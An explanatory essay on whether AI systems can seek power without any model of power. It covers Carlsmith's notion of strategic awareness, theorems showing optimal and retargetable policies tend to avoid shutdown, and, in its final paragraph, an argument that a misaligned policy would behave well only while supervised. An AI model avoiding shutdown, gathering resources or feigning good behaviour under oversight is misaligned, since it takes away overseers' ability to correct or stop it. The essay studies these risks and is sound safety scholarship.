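# Power-seeking by AI systems that have no model of power

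## What strategic awareness is and how to test whether a case needed it

Power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system reliably gains or keeps the means to affect the world, such as money, computing resources, influence over people, or its own continued operation. Most writing on the subject concerns systems that understand their situation, work out that more power would serve their goals, and act on that conclusion. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of this reasoning, called instrumental convergence. He argued that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to share them.

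An AI system might end up with power even though nothing in it represents what power is or does, just as a virus can cross a continent without any notion of continents. Researchers have offered mathematical theorems, trained game-playing agents, recommender systems and competition between AI products as evidence that this could happen. To judge this evidence, we need to know exactly what the system is supposed to lack.

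### Power, planning and strategic awareness

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out a six-step argument for AI catastrophe and assigns a rough probability to each step. Carlsmith defines power roughly as whatever would help many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. He also suggests thinking of power in terms of options, because the more outcomes an agent can reach, the more likely it is that they include one it ranks highly. In a 2025 essay, he includes freedom, resources, survival, protection from modification, self-improvement, security and social influence. A full battery or a bank balance therefore counts as power, even if no one else loses by the agent having it.

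Carlsmith says a system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. His main example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, who uses a model of what different actions would lead to and picks the actions with the best outcomes. A system can qualify whatever its internal machinery, as long as it is close enough to this pattern that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans this way. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, qualifies. Thermostats and forest fires do not, even though a fire persistently tends towards a certain kind of result.

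Strategic awareness, a further condition, requires a model broad and accurate enough to represent what would result from gaining and keeping power over people and the physical environment. Carlsmith's test is whether the system could use its model to answer, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo plans many moves ahead, but it fails the test because its model covers only the Go board, not the computer it runs on. In 2021 Carlsmith thought self-driving cars failed too, though he had not looked into them closely. He counted them as planners, but as he understood them, they combined route-finding on a very thin model of the world with short-range predictions of what other road users would do. According to *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, a strategically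 aware system would have to grasp that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, and that its programmers are agents it can model.

To be strategically aware, a system must *use* its model of power in making its plans. Carlsmith's 2021 report gives the example of a large language model, a network trained to predict human text, that responds to a prompt with an excellent business plan. The language model did not choose its words by predicting their effects and preferring those effects to others. Even a rich store of knowledge about power would not make such a system strategically aware. The report's judgments applied only to particular systems. By 2025 Carlsmith thought that existing AI agents already met several of his conditions, including planning and planning-driven behaviour, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to say whether the plans those agents search through include seizing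 power.

Other researchers define power-seeking by conduct alone. *SysAdmin* (2026) is a benchmark in which a language model acts as an autonomous system administrator with orders to use no more access than the job needs. It counts any attempt to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires as power-seeking. Conduct is a sensible thing to measure because researchers can observe it more easily than they can inspect a network's reasoning. But a model could get a high score out of habit, with no view of where the extra access might lead, so a high score doesn't establish whether the model has strategic awareness.

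### Three ways of seeking power

A few terms from machine learning help explain how behaviour can look purposeful without a purpose behind it. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, and it can be a large neural network or a simple lookup table. *Reward* is the number that *training* is meant to increase. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error form of training that matters most here, lets a policy act, scores the results, and makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely. After enough rounds the policy does well, though the procedure need not record why those actions work.

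*Selection* works on a population of variants. Some spread or stay in use while others disappear, and the survivors' traits become common. People may select on purpose, as breeders do, but the process does not require anyone to foresee its result.

"Seeking power" can mean three things. A system may plan for power, choosing an action because its model predicts what the power would make possible. Training may have reinforced actions that happened to gather resources or keep the system running. Or selection may have favoured the system because it had power, so that it survived when weaker variants did not.

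A pathogen seeks power only by selection: strains that spread become common, and no strain contains a model of anything. Carlsmith's report gives the example of agents that OpenAI trained to play hide and seek in a simulated world. They learned to grab and lock blocks and ramps, although their reward depended only on hiding or finding. Reward therefore shaped them towards controlling resources, but how far they planned is unclear. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or post, is shaped by rewards such as viewing time, and also by selection if its owners keep whichever version holds the most attention. A language-model agent, which acts in the world through software tools, may well be able to answer both of Carlsmith's questions in words, but it plans for power only if those answers affect what it does.

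A system can also move from one category to another over time. Carlsmith raises the possibility that power is at first only useful to a system, and that reinforcement then leads the system to value it for its own sake. Such a system would have learned to seek power through reward and would later plan for it.

### Four questions and a cleaning robot

Any reported case of unaware power-seeking can be put through the same four questions:

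1. What did the system gain, and does the gain widen what it can later bring about?
2. What process produced the behaviour?
3. Does anything represent the consequences of power, and if so, where?
4. Does the gain last when people act against it?

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner whose policy is a small table. At its charger it can head for the room next door or for one at the far end of the house. The near room yields 10 points of reward for dust collected, and the robot always gets back. The far room is dirtier and yields 12, but one time in five the battery dies on the way home and the robot earns nothing more in that training run. A run lasts ten trips, and the table has no column for how many trips remain, so the robot must settle on one habit. Staying near earns 10 × 10 = 100 points. Going far earns 12 on each trip the robot survives to start, and its chance of starting falls by a fifth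 each time:

12 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹) ≈ 54.

Training therefore produces a robot that stays near its charger.

It gained continued operation. After ten trips, the far-ranging robot would have about a 90% chance of having broken down, while the other is still running and charged. A charged robot can do everything a stranded one can and much more, so the gain is power in Carlsmith's sense, though very little. Asking what the system gained helps avoid counting all harm as power. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid that, in certain storms, wrongly sends electricity to town A and none to town B. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system has gained nothing it could use later. It would have gained something if it had hacked into more computers to improve its calculations or resisted being removed from the grid.

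Training on reward produced the habit, and one can check this by changing the training. In runs of one trip, going to the far room scores 12 points and staying near the charger scores 10. With two trips the far room still scores higher, by 21.6 to 20, and staying near scores higher only from three trips onward. If someone retrained the robot on one-trip runs and it still stayed near the charger, the explanation would be wrong. The same habit could instead have come from a manufacturer shipping fifty designs and dropping those that customers returned most often, or from an engineer writing a rule to stay close.

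*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes real robots that faced a similar problem under selection. The small wheeled robots moved around a dark arena, and each had a simulated battery that ran down over 50 cycles of sensing and moving. A robot recharged only when it passed over a black patch in one corner, beneath a small light. The experiment lasted 150 cycles, so a robot had to return to the patch at least twice to keep moving throughout. The experimenters wanted to know whether homing, the ability to find the way back, could evolve. Earlier work had suggested that homing requires an internal representation of the surroundings. The third question therefore needs a separate answer, because knowing that selection was at work does not tell us what it produced.

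Nothing in the vacuum cleaner represents the consequences of power. Its table may have a row for "battery low", but that row doesn't predict what a working battery would allow the robot to do, so nothing in the robot answers either of Carlsmith's questions. The engineer who set the length of the runs may have understood that long runs favour robots that stay operational, in which case there was awareness outside the robot. A system made of several parts may also be strategically aware even if no single part is. Carlsmith sketches an automated chief executive assembled from separate systems that generate plans, predict their earnings, judge whether people would find them legal and ethical, and divide them into tasks.

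If a policy is harder to read than a table, observers can still probe it, for example by telling the robot that the charger is dead. If the robot acts on a model of the house, and the message reaches that model, it should change course at once. A robot acting on habit will keep going back to the dead charger until further training changes its behaviour.

The last question is whether the system adapts when someone opposes it. If the owner moves the charger to another floor, the table still sends the robot to the old spot, where its battery runs out and it can do nothing more. The robot lacks what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls *strategic competence*, the ability to anticipate other agents' responses, revise plans and adapt when a first attempt fails. The paper distinguishes this from skill at technical tasks. It also notes that an error can have large consequences without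 any planning against human opposition, so a "no" here doesn't guarantee that a system is harmless. If the manufacturer retrains the robot after every move, the charging habit will keep coming back, but the adaptation will come from the manufacturer's training loop.

### Two errors

A behaviour can be useful without being planned. Carlsmith gives the example of squirrels, which bury nuts for the winter. Someone reasoning only from the usefulness of this behaviour would conclude that squirrels have long-range foresight. He argues that the same reasoning would have predicted that cars could not drive themselves without a broad understanding of what is going on around them. Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record of inferring what a machine will need for a task from how humans do it.

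Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a related gap in the argument for instrumental convergence. Showing that power would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals does not show that the agent will pursue power, which is harder to establish. He notes that money would serve most of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. His argument is about agents with several goals, but the gap is wider still for a system with no clear goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the case for convergence for agents that are at least instrumentally rational, meaning that they choose suitable means to their ends, which a lookup table does not do. Thorstad also discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places full of keys,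 collected keys and ignored the chests. He describes it as having developed a goal of collecting keys. That may be right, but a habit of moving towards keys would produce the same behaviour.

The opposite error is to deny that a system plans because its training had no foresight. Evolution has no foresight either, yet it produced human beings, who plan constantly. A training procedure that only raises and lowers scores can favour a network that plans, because planning scores well. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that this can happen even in *model-free* reinforcement learning, which gives the system no explicit model for predicting the results of its actions. The network can learn to plan internally while it learns to choose actions or estimate their value. The designers may not expect this and, on Carlsmith's account, may be unable to tell whether it has happened.

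The vacuum cleaner shows that the training method tells us little about what a trained system models. Suppose its table were replaced with a large network, trained on the same reward in ten thousand houses where chargers break and people unplug them. A fixed habit would do badly there, so the network that scores best might well contain a map and some way of predicting which sockets will still be live, even though the training algorithm has no more foresight than before. That network still might not represent what an off switch is for.

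## Reading the theorem on optimal policies

The best-known mathematical result on power-seeking also involves an off switch, which puts the agent in a state it cannot leave. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a version of instrumental convergence in 2008, and well-known researchers were still debating the idea in 2019. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned part of it into theorems about *optimal policies*, which earn as much reward as their environment allows. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning reward make it optimal to keep options open. If the agent can be shut down, avoiding shutdown is therefore often optimal.

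### An environment without rewards

The theorems concern a finite *Markov decision process* (MDP), a standard model of an agent making choices one step at a time. An MDP has a list of states, a list of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. In the video game Pac-Man, where the player steers a character through a maze while ghosts chase it, the state is everything on the screen. The agent always sees the full state.

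A *reward function* gives each state a number, the reward for being there. Turner and colleagues start without one, using only the facts about what leads to what. They hold these facts fixed and ask how the best behaviour changes from one reward function to another.

The *discount rate*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. At γ = 0.5, a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as an immediate one. When γ is close to 1, nearly all of an agent's total reward comes from where it ends up in the long run.

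The proofs become much easier with a *visit distribution*, which records how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. If an agent starts in one state, moves to another and stays there for good, the starting state gets 1 and the other gets γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). The policy's value under a reward function is the sum of each state's entry multiplied by that state's reward.

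The environment alone determines which visit distributions the agent can choose from, and the reward function determines only which of them scores highest. Some distributions are never the single best choice, whatever the reward function. For example, if an agent can stay forever in either of two rooms, walking back and forth between them never beats staying in the better one.

### POWER and a worked example

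Turner and colleagues write POWER in capitals to distinguish their measure from the everyday idea. It captures how well an agent could do from a given state if it always acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R is a reward function, and V\*(s) is the value of the best policy for R starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front rescales the result so that POWER lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do. In effect, POWER is the reward per step, from the next step onwards, that an agent that always chooses optimally could get on average across the reward functions it might face.

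The paper's running example has a starting state with three exits. One leads to a dead end, where the agent stays forever. The left exit leads through a passage to rooms A and B. The agent can stay in A as long as it likes, but if it enters B it must go back to A on the next step. The right exit leads through a passage to rooms C and D, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. Suppose each state gets its own reward, a random number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely.

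At the dead end the agent has no choices. It gets the same reward at every step, drawn at random with mean 1/2, so POWER is 1/2.

In room C the agent can stay put or move to D and stay there, so it can always get the larger of two random numbers. The largest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so POWER in room C is 2/3 at every discount rate.

Room A falls between them. Call the rewards in the two left-hand rooms a and b. If the agent stays in A, it averages a per step. If it keeps alternating, it gets b, then a, then b again, and after rescaling this comes to (b + γa)/(1 + γ). Alternating is better exactly when b is larger than a, so the best the agent can do is (the larger of a and b, plus γa)/(1 + γ). Since the larger of the two averages 2/3 and a averages 1/2,

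POWER(A, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

At γ = 0.9 this is 1.117/1.9, or about 0.588. When γ is near 0 it is close to 2/3, because only the next step matters and the agent can spend that step in either room. As γ approaches 1 it falls to about 0.583, because the agent can't stay in B even if B is the better room.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Which of two actions seeks more POWER can depend on the discount rate. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal guide to an early version of the theory, Turner imagines two roommates who agree that one will pick tonight's ice cream shop and the other will pick where they live next year. The roommate who picks the shop has more POWER at low discount rates, and the one who picks the home has more at high ones.

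### Counting reward functions

POWER measures what an agent could do, so Turner and colleagues need a further argument to show what optimal agents tend to do. Since there are infinitely many reward functions, they sort the functions into groups. The *orbit* of a reward function contains every reward function you can get by rearranging the same rewards among the states. If three states have rewards 1, 0 and 0, the orbit has three members, one for each place the 1 could go. If the three rewards are all different, it has six.

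A simple game in Turner's guide shows how the counting works. At the start, the agent can take candy and keep it forever, or wait and then choose either chocolate or a hug to keep forever. Assume γ is close enough to 1 that only the final outcome matters. If the three outcomes have rewards 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them. Candy gets the 3 in two of these, so waiting is optimal in the other four. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, there are three arrangements. Waiting is strictly better in one of them and ties with candy in the other two. If all three rewards are equal, the choices always tie. No orbit has more arrangements that favour candy than arrangements that favour waiting.

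The general proof needs a way to swap states in pairs that turns every future available after one action into a future available after the other. In the running example, this swaps A with C, B with D, and the two passages with each other. Everything the agent can do on the left then has an exact copy on the right. The reverse isn't true, because the agent can stay in D but not in B.

Now take any reward function under which going left is strictly better, and swap the rewards in this way. Each left-hand future has a copy on the right that now earns what the left-hand one earned before, so going right is now worth at least as much as going left used to be. Each left-hand future now earns what its copy used to earn, so going left is now worth at most what going right used to be. Together these give

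right after the swap ≥ left before the swap > right before the swap ≥ left after the swap,

so the swapped reward function favours going right. Repeating the swap restores the original, which means that two different left-favouring functions can never turn into the same right-favouring one. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many reward functions that favour right as favour left.

Going right can also be better both before and after the swap. Suppose D has reward 1, B has 0.9 and every other state has 0. With γ close to 1, staying in D earns about 1 per step, while alternating between A and B earns about 0.45. After the swap, D has 0.9 and B has 1, so going right earns about 0.9 and going left about 0.5. Going left can't be better both times.

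When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that every orbit has at least as many members strictly favouring it as strictly favouring the alternative. This compares two actions and doesn't guarantee that either is usually optimal. In the running example, when rewards are uniformly random and only the long-run average counts, going right is optimal for about 47% of reward functions, which is more than going left (29%) or taking the dead end (24%) but still less than half.

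### From counting to shutdown

Few environments have one set of futures that exactly copies another at every discount rate. Theorem 6.13 of the paper covers many more cases by looking only at long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. The agent's score then depends only on its long-run pattern of behaviour, not on rewards collected along the way. The paper represents this pattern as a *recurrent state distribution*, the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. In the running example, the agent could stay forever in the dead end, in A, in C or in D, or it could alternate between A and B or between C and D.

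The theorem compares a larger set of long-run patterns with a smaller one, under two conditions:

1. Some way of swapping states in pairs turns every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger set.
2. The patterns in these two sets share no states with any remaining pattern that could be the single best choice for some reward function.

Given both conditions, optimal policies end up in the larger set rather than the smaller one for most reward functions, in the sense above. The second condition is there because both sets are also compared with all the other patterns. If they shared states with those patterns, swapping the rewards could also change the other patterns' values.

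Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a state X where the agent could stay forever, assuming there is at least one other such state, Y. The smaller set contains only staying in X, and the larger set contains every other long-run pattern. Swapping X and Y satisfies the first condition, and the second holds because the two sets together include every long-run pattern. So, for most reward functions, optimal policies don't end up staying in X.

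Now let X be the state of being switched off. The agent cannot leave that state, so it can end up elsewhere only if it never enters. Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown altogether. The same reasoning would not make a robot avoid the middle of a room, because the robot can leave it. The corollary implies only that the robot tends not to stay there forever.

By the corollary, avoiding shutdown is optimal at least half the time, ignoring ties. The share is usually much higher when there are many alternatives. Suppose the agent could stay forever in any of n states, including being off, and they all have different rewards. The off state has the highest reward in only 1/n of the ways to assign those rewards to the states, so shutdown is optimal in at most 1/n of them. Turner's guide gives a similar case from tic-tac-toe, with random rewards for the final positions and a fixed opponent.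 At one point, all but one of the available moves end the game, and the remaining move leaves five final positions open. That move is optimal for half of all reward functions, and each of the others for a tenth.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with a moment in Pac-Man when moving left would run into a ghost and end the game. They keep the rules of the game but drop its score, so that any screen could carry any reward. A few reward functions make the game-over screen the best place to be, so going left is optimal. But a player who avoids the ghost can reach thousands of other long-run patterns, so most reward functions make it optimal not to go left.

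The Pac-Man result depends on how death is represented. In the paper, the game-over screen shows where everything was when the player died, so dying later produces a different final state. Some of the thousands of alternatives to dying now may therefore be other deaths, and the corollary shows only that optimal policies tend to avoid this particular one. In his guide, Turner instead assumes that every death leads to the same generic screen, which gives the stronger result that optimal policies tend to avoid ghosts throughout the game.

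The same choice affects conclusions about switching off an AI system. Suppose a machine has 1,000 states where it could remain forever, and 900 of them are off states that differ only in how the room looked when the power went out. If all 1,000 have different rewards, an off state has the highest reward in 90% of the ways to assign those rewards to the states. The corollary still holds for each off state individually, but most reward functions now make it optimal to end up off. Turner himself says shutdown has a low chance of being optimal if it is a single terminal state. Treating shutdown as one state is a reasonable way to model a designer who cares only whether the machine is on or off, but it is still an assumption about which outcomes can have different rewards.

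### What the proof never uses

The proof requires the probabilities of moving between states, the futures these allow, a set of rewards and a way of swapping states, but nothing about how the agent makes its choices. A policy is optimal because of the reward it earns, whether it comes from a person, a neural network or a list of instructions. In any finite MDP, at least one optimal policy is a lookup table with one action for each state. In the candy game, the whole table could be "at the start, wait; after waiting, take chocolate". Like the robot vacuum cleaner's table, it contains nothing that could answer Carlsmith's questions.

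POWER is also a measure that the analyst calculates and the agent never uses. An agent with the table above has one reward function, in which chocolate has the highest reward, and it waits because waiting is the only way to get chocolate. The possibility of a hug makes no difference to what it does. That waiting leaves two options open matters only to someone comparing many possible reward functions, because waiting is optimal for more of them. The theorem can therefore predict that an agent will probably keep its options open even if the agent places no value on having options.

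The theorem is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that power-seeking doesn't require strategic awareness, but it starts with an optimal policy and doesn't explain how anyone would find one. With 20 states and 4 actions in each, there are more than a trillion possible tables, yet a standard algorithm can easily find the best one if it has an accurate model of the environment, and enough trial and error can often find it without one. In a large and varied environment, like the vacuum cleaner's ten thousand houses, a policy might need an internal model to come close to optimal. The theorem can't settle this because it treats a table and a strategic planner as the same policy if they choose the same actions.

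Turner and colleagues discuss a related problem in an appendix. There is some policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. Their definition of POWER ignores the difference between a policy existing and the agent being able to find it, because it assumes the agent can find the best policy for any reward function.

In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent goes left or right and then chooses from an astronomically large number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half lead to another. On the right, one action leads to a third outcome, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. With uniformly random rewards and γ = 1, an agent that always picks the best outcome averages 3/4 on the right, where it has three outcomes, and 2/3 on the left, where it has two. But an agent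 that learns by trying actions at random would almost certainly never find the two special actions. The right side then offers it only one outcome, with an average of 1/2, so it has more power on the left. They therefore also define a version of POWER based on the best policies the agent can find. Under that version, an agent can gain power just by learning more about its environment.

### Where the theorem stops

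Turner and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, but in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to decision-makers that need not be optimal but whose choices can be redirected by changing their settings.

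Theorem 6.13 also needs long-run patterns that match exactly under some swap, and irregular randomness in an environment can make such matches hard to find. Turner and colleagues think that many environments used in reinforcement learning are regular enough. For instance, if a robot can move freely between three similar rooms, its long-run patterns fall into three matching groups, one for each room.

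"Most" reward functions means most members of each orbit, with every member counting equally, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. Shutdown might be optimal in only one arrangement in a thousand, yet a designer who wants a machine that accepts being switched off would be looking for that one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to avoid ones that encourage harmful power-seeking. The swap argument gives this worry some support, since every reward function that favours the smaller set of options has a counterpart, with the same rewards on different states, that favours the larger set. How likely a designer is to pick the counterpart by mistake depends on how people write and test reward functions, which the argument doesn't address. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not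 show* discusses the wider question of how far such theorems bear on the risk from AI.

Seeking POWER isn't always optimal either. One of the paper's appendices describes an agent that can go north, where it can reach three lasting outcomes, or north-east, where it can reach only two of them. Going north gives it more POWER (3/4 compared with 2/3), but going north-east is better for two thirds of uniformly random reward functions, because the agent reaches the two shared outcomes sooner that way. North is better only when the third outcome is the best. An optimal agent will also often use up power it already has, as people spend their savings. For this reason, Turner and colleagues prove that seeking POWER tends to be optimal only under particular conditions.

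Some of the behaviour the theorem predicts is harmless. In the paper's example, a robot moves through a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase would permanently remove some of the robot's options, so the results suggest that optimal policies tend to leave it alone. The paper conjectures that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but its theorems don't prove this. The model treats other agents only as part of the environment, like the tic-tac-toe opponent whose replies follow a fixed rule, so it doesn't represent how people might change their plans if they noticed a machine resisting shutdown.

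Turner has since become much more doubtful about the theory's practical value. In 2023 he added a note to his guide calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. His main objection was that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorem assumes that the agent is optimal, so the reward function determines which policy it follows. In real training, reward only adjusts a policy, which may never become optimal.

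## Carrying the theorem over to trained systems

By the time Turner added that note, he and Prasad Tadepalli had published the more general theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. It covers far more systems than the theorem on optimal policies, including some that ignore reward. It is much less clear whether the general theorem covers the systems companies train.

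### Choosers that need not be optimal

Turner and Tadepalli start with a simplified Pac-Man that has three possible endings: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. They then consider any procedure that picks one of these endings, perhaps with some randomness, and has adjustable settings, such as a reward function or the position of a dial.

The procedure is *simply retargetable* from death to survival if one fixed rearrangement of the settings turns every setting that favours death into one that favours survival. It is *n-fold retargetable* if there are n such rearrangements, every setting they produce is one that the case allows, and no two of them ever produce the same setting.

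Theorem 3.6 then guarantees that, in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour survival as favour death. The proof starts with the k settings in an orbit that favour death. Each of the n rearrangements turns them into k different settings that favour survival. These n groups don't overlap, so together they contain n × k settings.

For example, there are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings:

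| Death | Cherry | Apple | Agent that picks the highest | Agent that picks the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | death |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | death |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | cherry |

An agent that picks the ending with the highest value dies in the top two of the six rows and survives in the other four. Swapping the values of death and cherry turns the top two rows into the third and fourth, and swapping death and apple turns them into the fifth and sixth. The agent's decision procedure is therefore two-fold retargetable.

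The last column shows an agent that always picks the ending with the lowest value. This agent is not rational, but it also survives in four of the six rows. Another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples has no values, only a dial with six positions. The player dies at position 1 and survives at the other five. Swapping position 1 with each of the others gives five rearrangements, so survival is favored five to one. Whoever built the dial chose that ratio and could have made five positions fatal instead.

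An agent that ignores its settings and picks an ending at random survives two times out of three. It meets the condition trivially, because no setting makes it favour death. An agent that always picks death fails the condition, because no change of settings can make it choose anything else. An agent that always picks the cherry is also unaffected by its settings, but it passes for the same reason as the random one.

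As with the theorem on optimal policies, none of this requires the system to deliberate. A system can meet the condition and keep itself running without understanding what staying in operation makes possible.

However, the agents in the table automatically get the ending they pick. In a real environment, something has to give an agent the skill to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli point out that driving to a randomly chosen destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random.

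For trained systems, Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy, and power-seeking to the resulting policy. The policy itself may be completely fixed. The robot vacuum cleaner's table will send it back to its charger even if someone now changes the reward, but the same training with shorter runs would have produced a robot that went to the far room.

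### What a trained player would do in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. The game is very hard for learning programs because rewards are so rare. The main question is whether a trained player would tend to leave the first room, since leaving opens up far more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli answer it with semi-formal arguments and run no experiments.

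The answer depends on which rewards one rearranges. The player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose one rearranges the rewards for the opening move itself. An agent that picks the best-rewarded move then chooses one of the other four actions under at least four times as many arrangements as it chooses down. A program that learns the rewards by trial and error shows the same four-to-one tendency.

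Now suppose the player will die unless it goes down the ladder at once. Rearranging the rewards for opening moves implies that most agents die, while rearranging the rewards for later outcomes implies that most go down the ladder and live. Both calculations are correct, so predicting what a real agent will do requires knowing whether its training attaches rewards to opening moves or to later outcomes.

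To study whether an agent leaves the first room, Turner and Tadepalli attach a reward to whatever screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside that room than inside it, because the player can hold different items, have a different score and be in a different place. If there were 10,000 times as many, an agent that always reached the best-rewarded screen would leave under at least 10,000 times as many arrangements of the rewards as it would stay under.

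Few designers would give each screen its own arbitrary reward, so the paper also considers a simpler scheme that pays a fixed amount for each type of item the player holds at the end. Under this scheme, the result depends on how well the training algorithm explores. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the item rewards cannot send it elsewhere. A somewhat better algorithm might explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If training produces a player that stays in the first room with the key found there, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping their values then produces a player that leaves to get the sword.

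The guarantee is much weaker with this more realistic reward. When the reward was for screens, leaving won by thousands to one, but here, for the better algorithm, Turner and Tadepalli show only that leaving wins at least as often as staying.

They also speculate that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since algorithms are impressive largely because people can point them at many different tasks. On this view, reinforcement learning agents in 2022 posed little danger because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. This is plausible, but it only concerns competence. An algorithm that finds and remembers routes to distant rooms can be highly retargetable without representing what access to those rooms would be good for.

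### Goals learned in training

Neither theorem describes the goals a system learns in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to fill this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, meaning that it comes to represent some outcomes as good and others as bad. For simplicity they treat the goal as a reward function, which need not be the one used in training. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal.

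An agent's behaviour in training can be consistent with more than one goal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider the agent in a situation it never met in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to other states it has never met. Rewards in these new states had no effect on the agent's behaviour in training, so rearranging them gives a reward function that is still compatible with training.

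In this model, the agent receives a shutdown state's reward once, and nothing follows. Other states are *recurrent*, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. Suppose the agent can reach a room on its third step and return every four steps after that. If a visit on the first step counts as 1, the room's discounted visits add up to about 2.4 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.27 at γ = 0.5.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and shutting down is optimal. The shutdown reward must then be larger than the room's, because the room's reward counts 2.4 times and the shutdown reward counts once. Swapping the two rewards makes the larger one count 2.4 times and the smaller one once, so shutting down is no longer optimal. Each recurrent state whose discounted visits add up to more than 1 provides a separate swap of this kind. With n such states, the agent is n-fold retargetable, and at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals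 lead it to avoid shutdown, ignoring ties. This lower bound is half with one such state, 90% with nine and 99% with ninety-nine.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- the agent learns a goal;
- which compatible goal it learns is random;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- no reward is negative;
- γ is high;
- the agent can't get back to any state it knew in training.

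Some of these matter more than they seem to, including the range of possible rewards. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is one room where the agent can stay forever, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying is then worth ten times the room's reward per step, so shutdown is better only if its reward is more than ten times the room's. If both rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens 5% of the time. If they are drawn between −1 and 1, it happens half the time, because a negative reward also accumulates for as long as the agent stays. The range matters less when there are many rooms, since at least one of them will probably have a positive reward.

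The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the agent's goal is chosen at random. This means that training has no influence on how the agent values situations it hasn't seen. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects with the example of an unattended pet albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. You have never been in this situation, but you have learned enough about theft and snakes that you will almost certainly walk away, and adding more bad options barely changes that. If your goals in new situations were random, each extra option would make walking away less likely. Thorstad argues that today's leading systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

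This is a strong objection to the n/(n + 1) figure, and CoinRun supports it. A random draw would have sent the agents to arbitrary places in the new levels, but they went to the end, which is a natural extension of what training had rewarded. CoinRun also shows that the natural extension may not be what the designers wanted. If learned goals carry over to new situations in regular ways, we need to know whether those regularities make power-seeking more or less likely.

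*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a highly capable policy with broad, misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high reward in training, which would reinforce the misaligned goals behind its good behaviour. If this is right, training is biased towards dangerous, power-seeking goals. This account is more realistic than a random draw, but it only applies to a policy that can predict how its supervisors will respond, which requires a good deal of strategic awareness.

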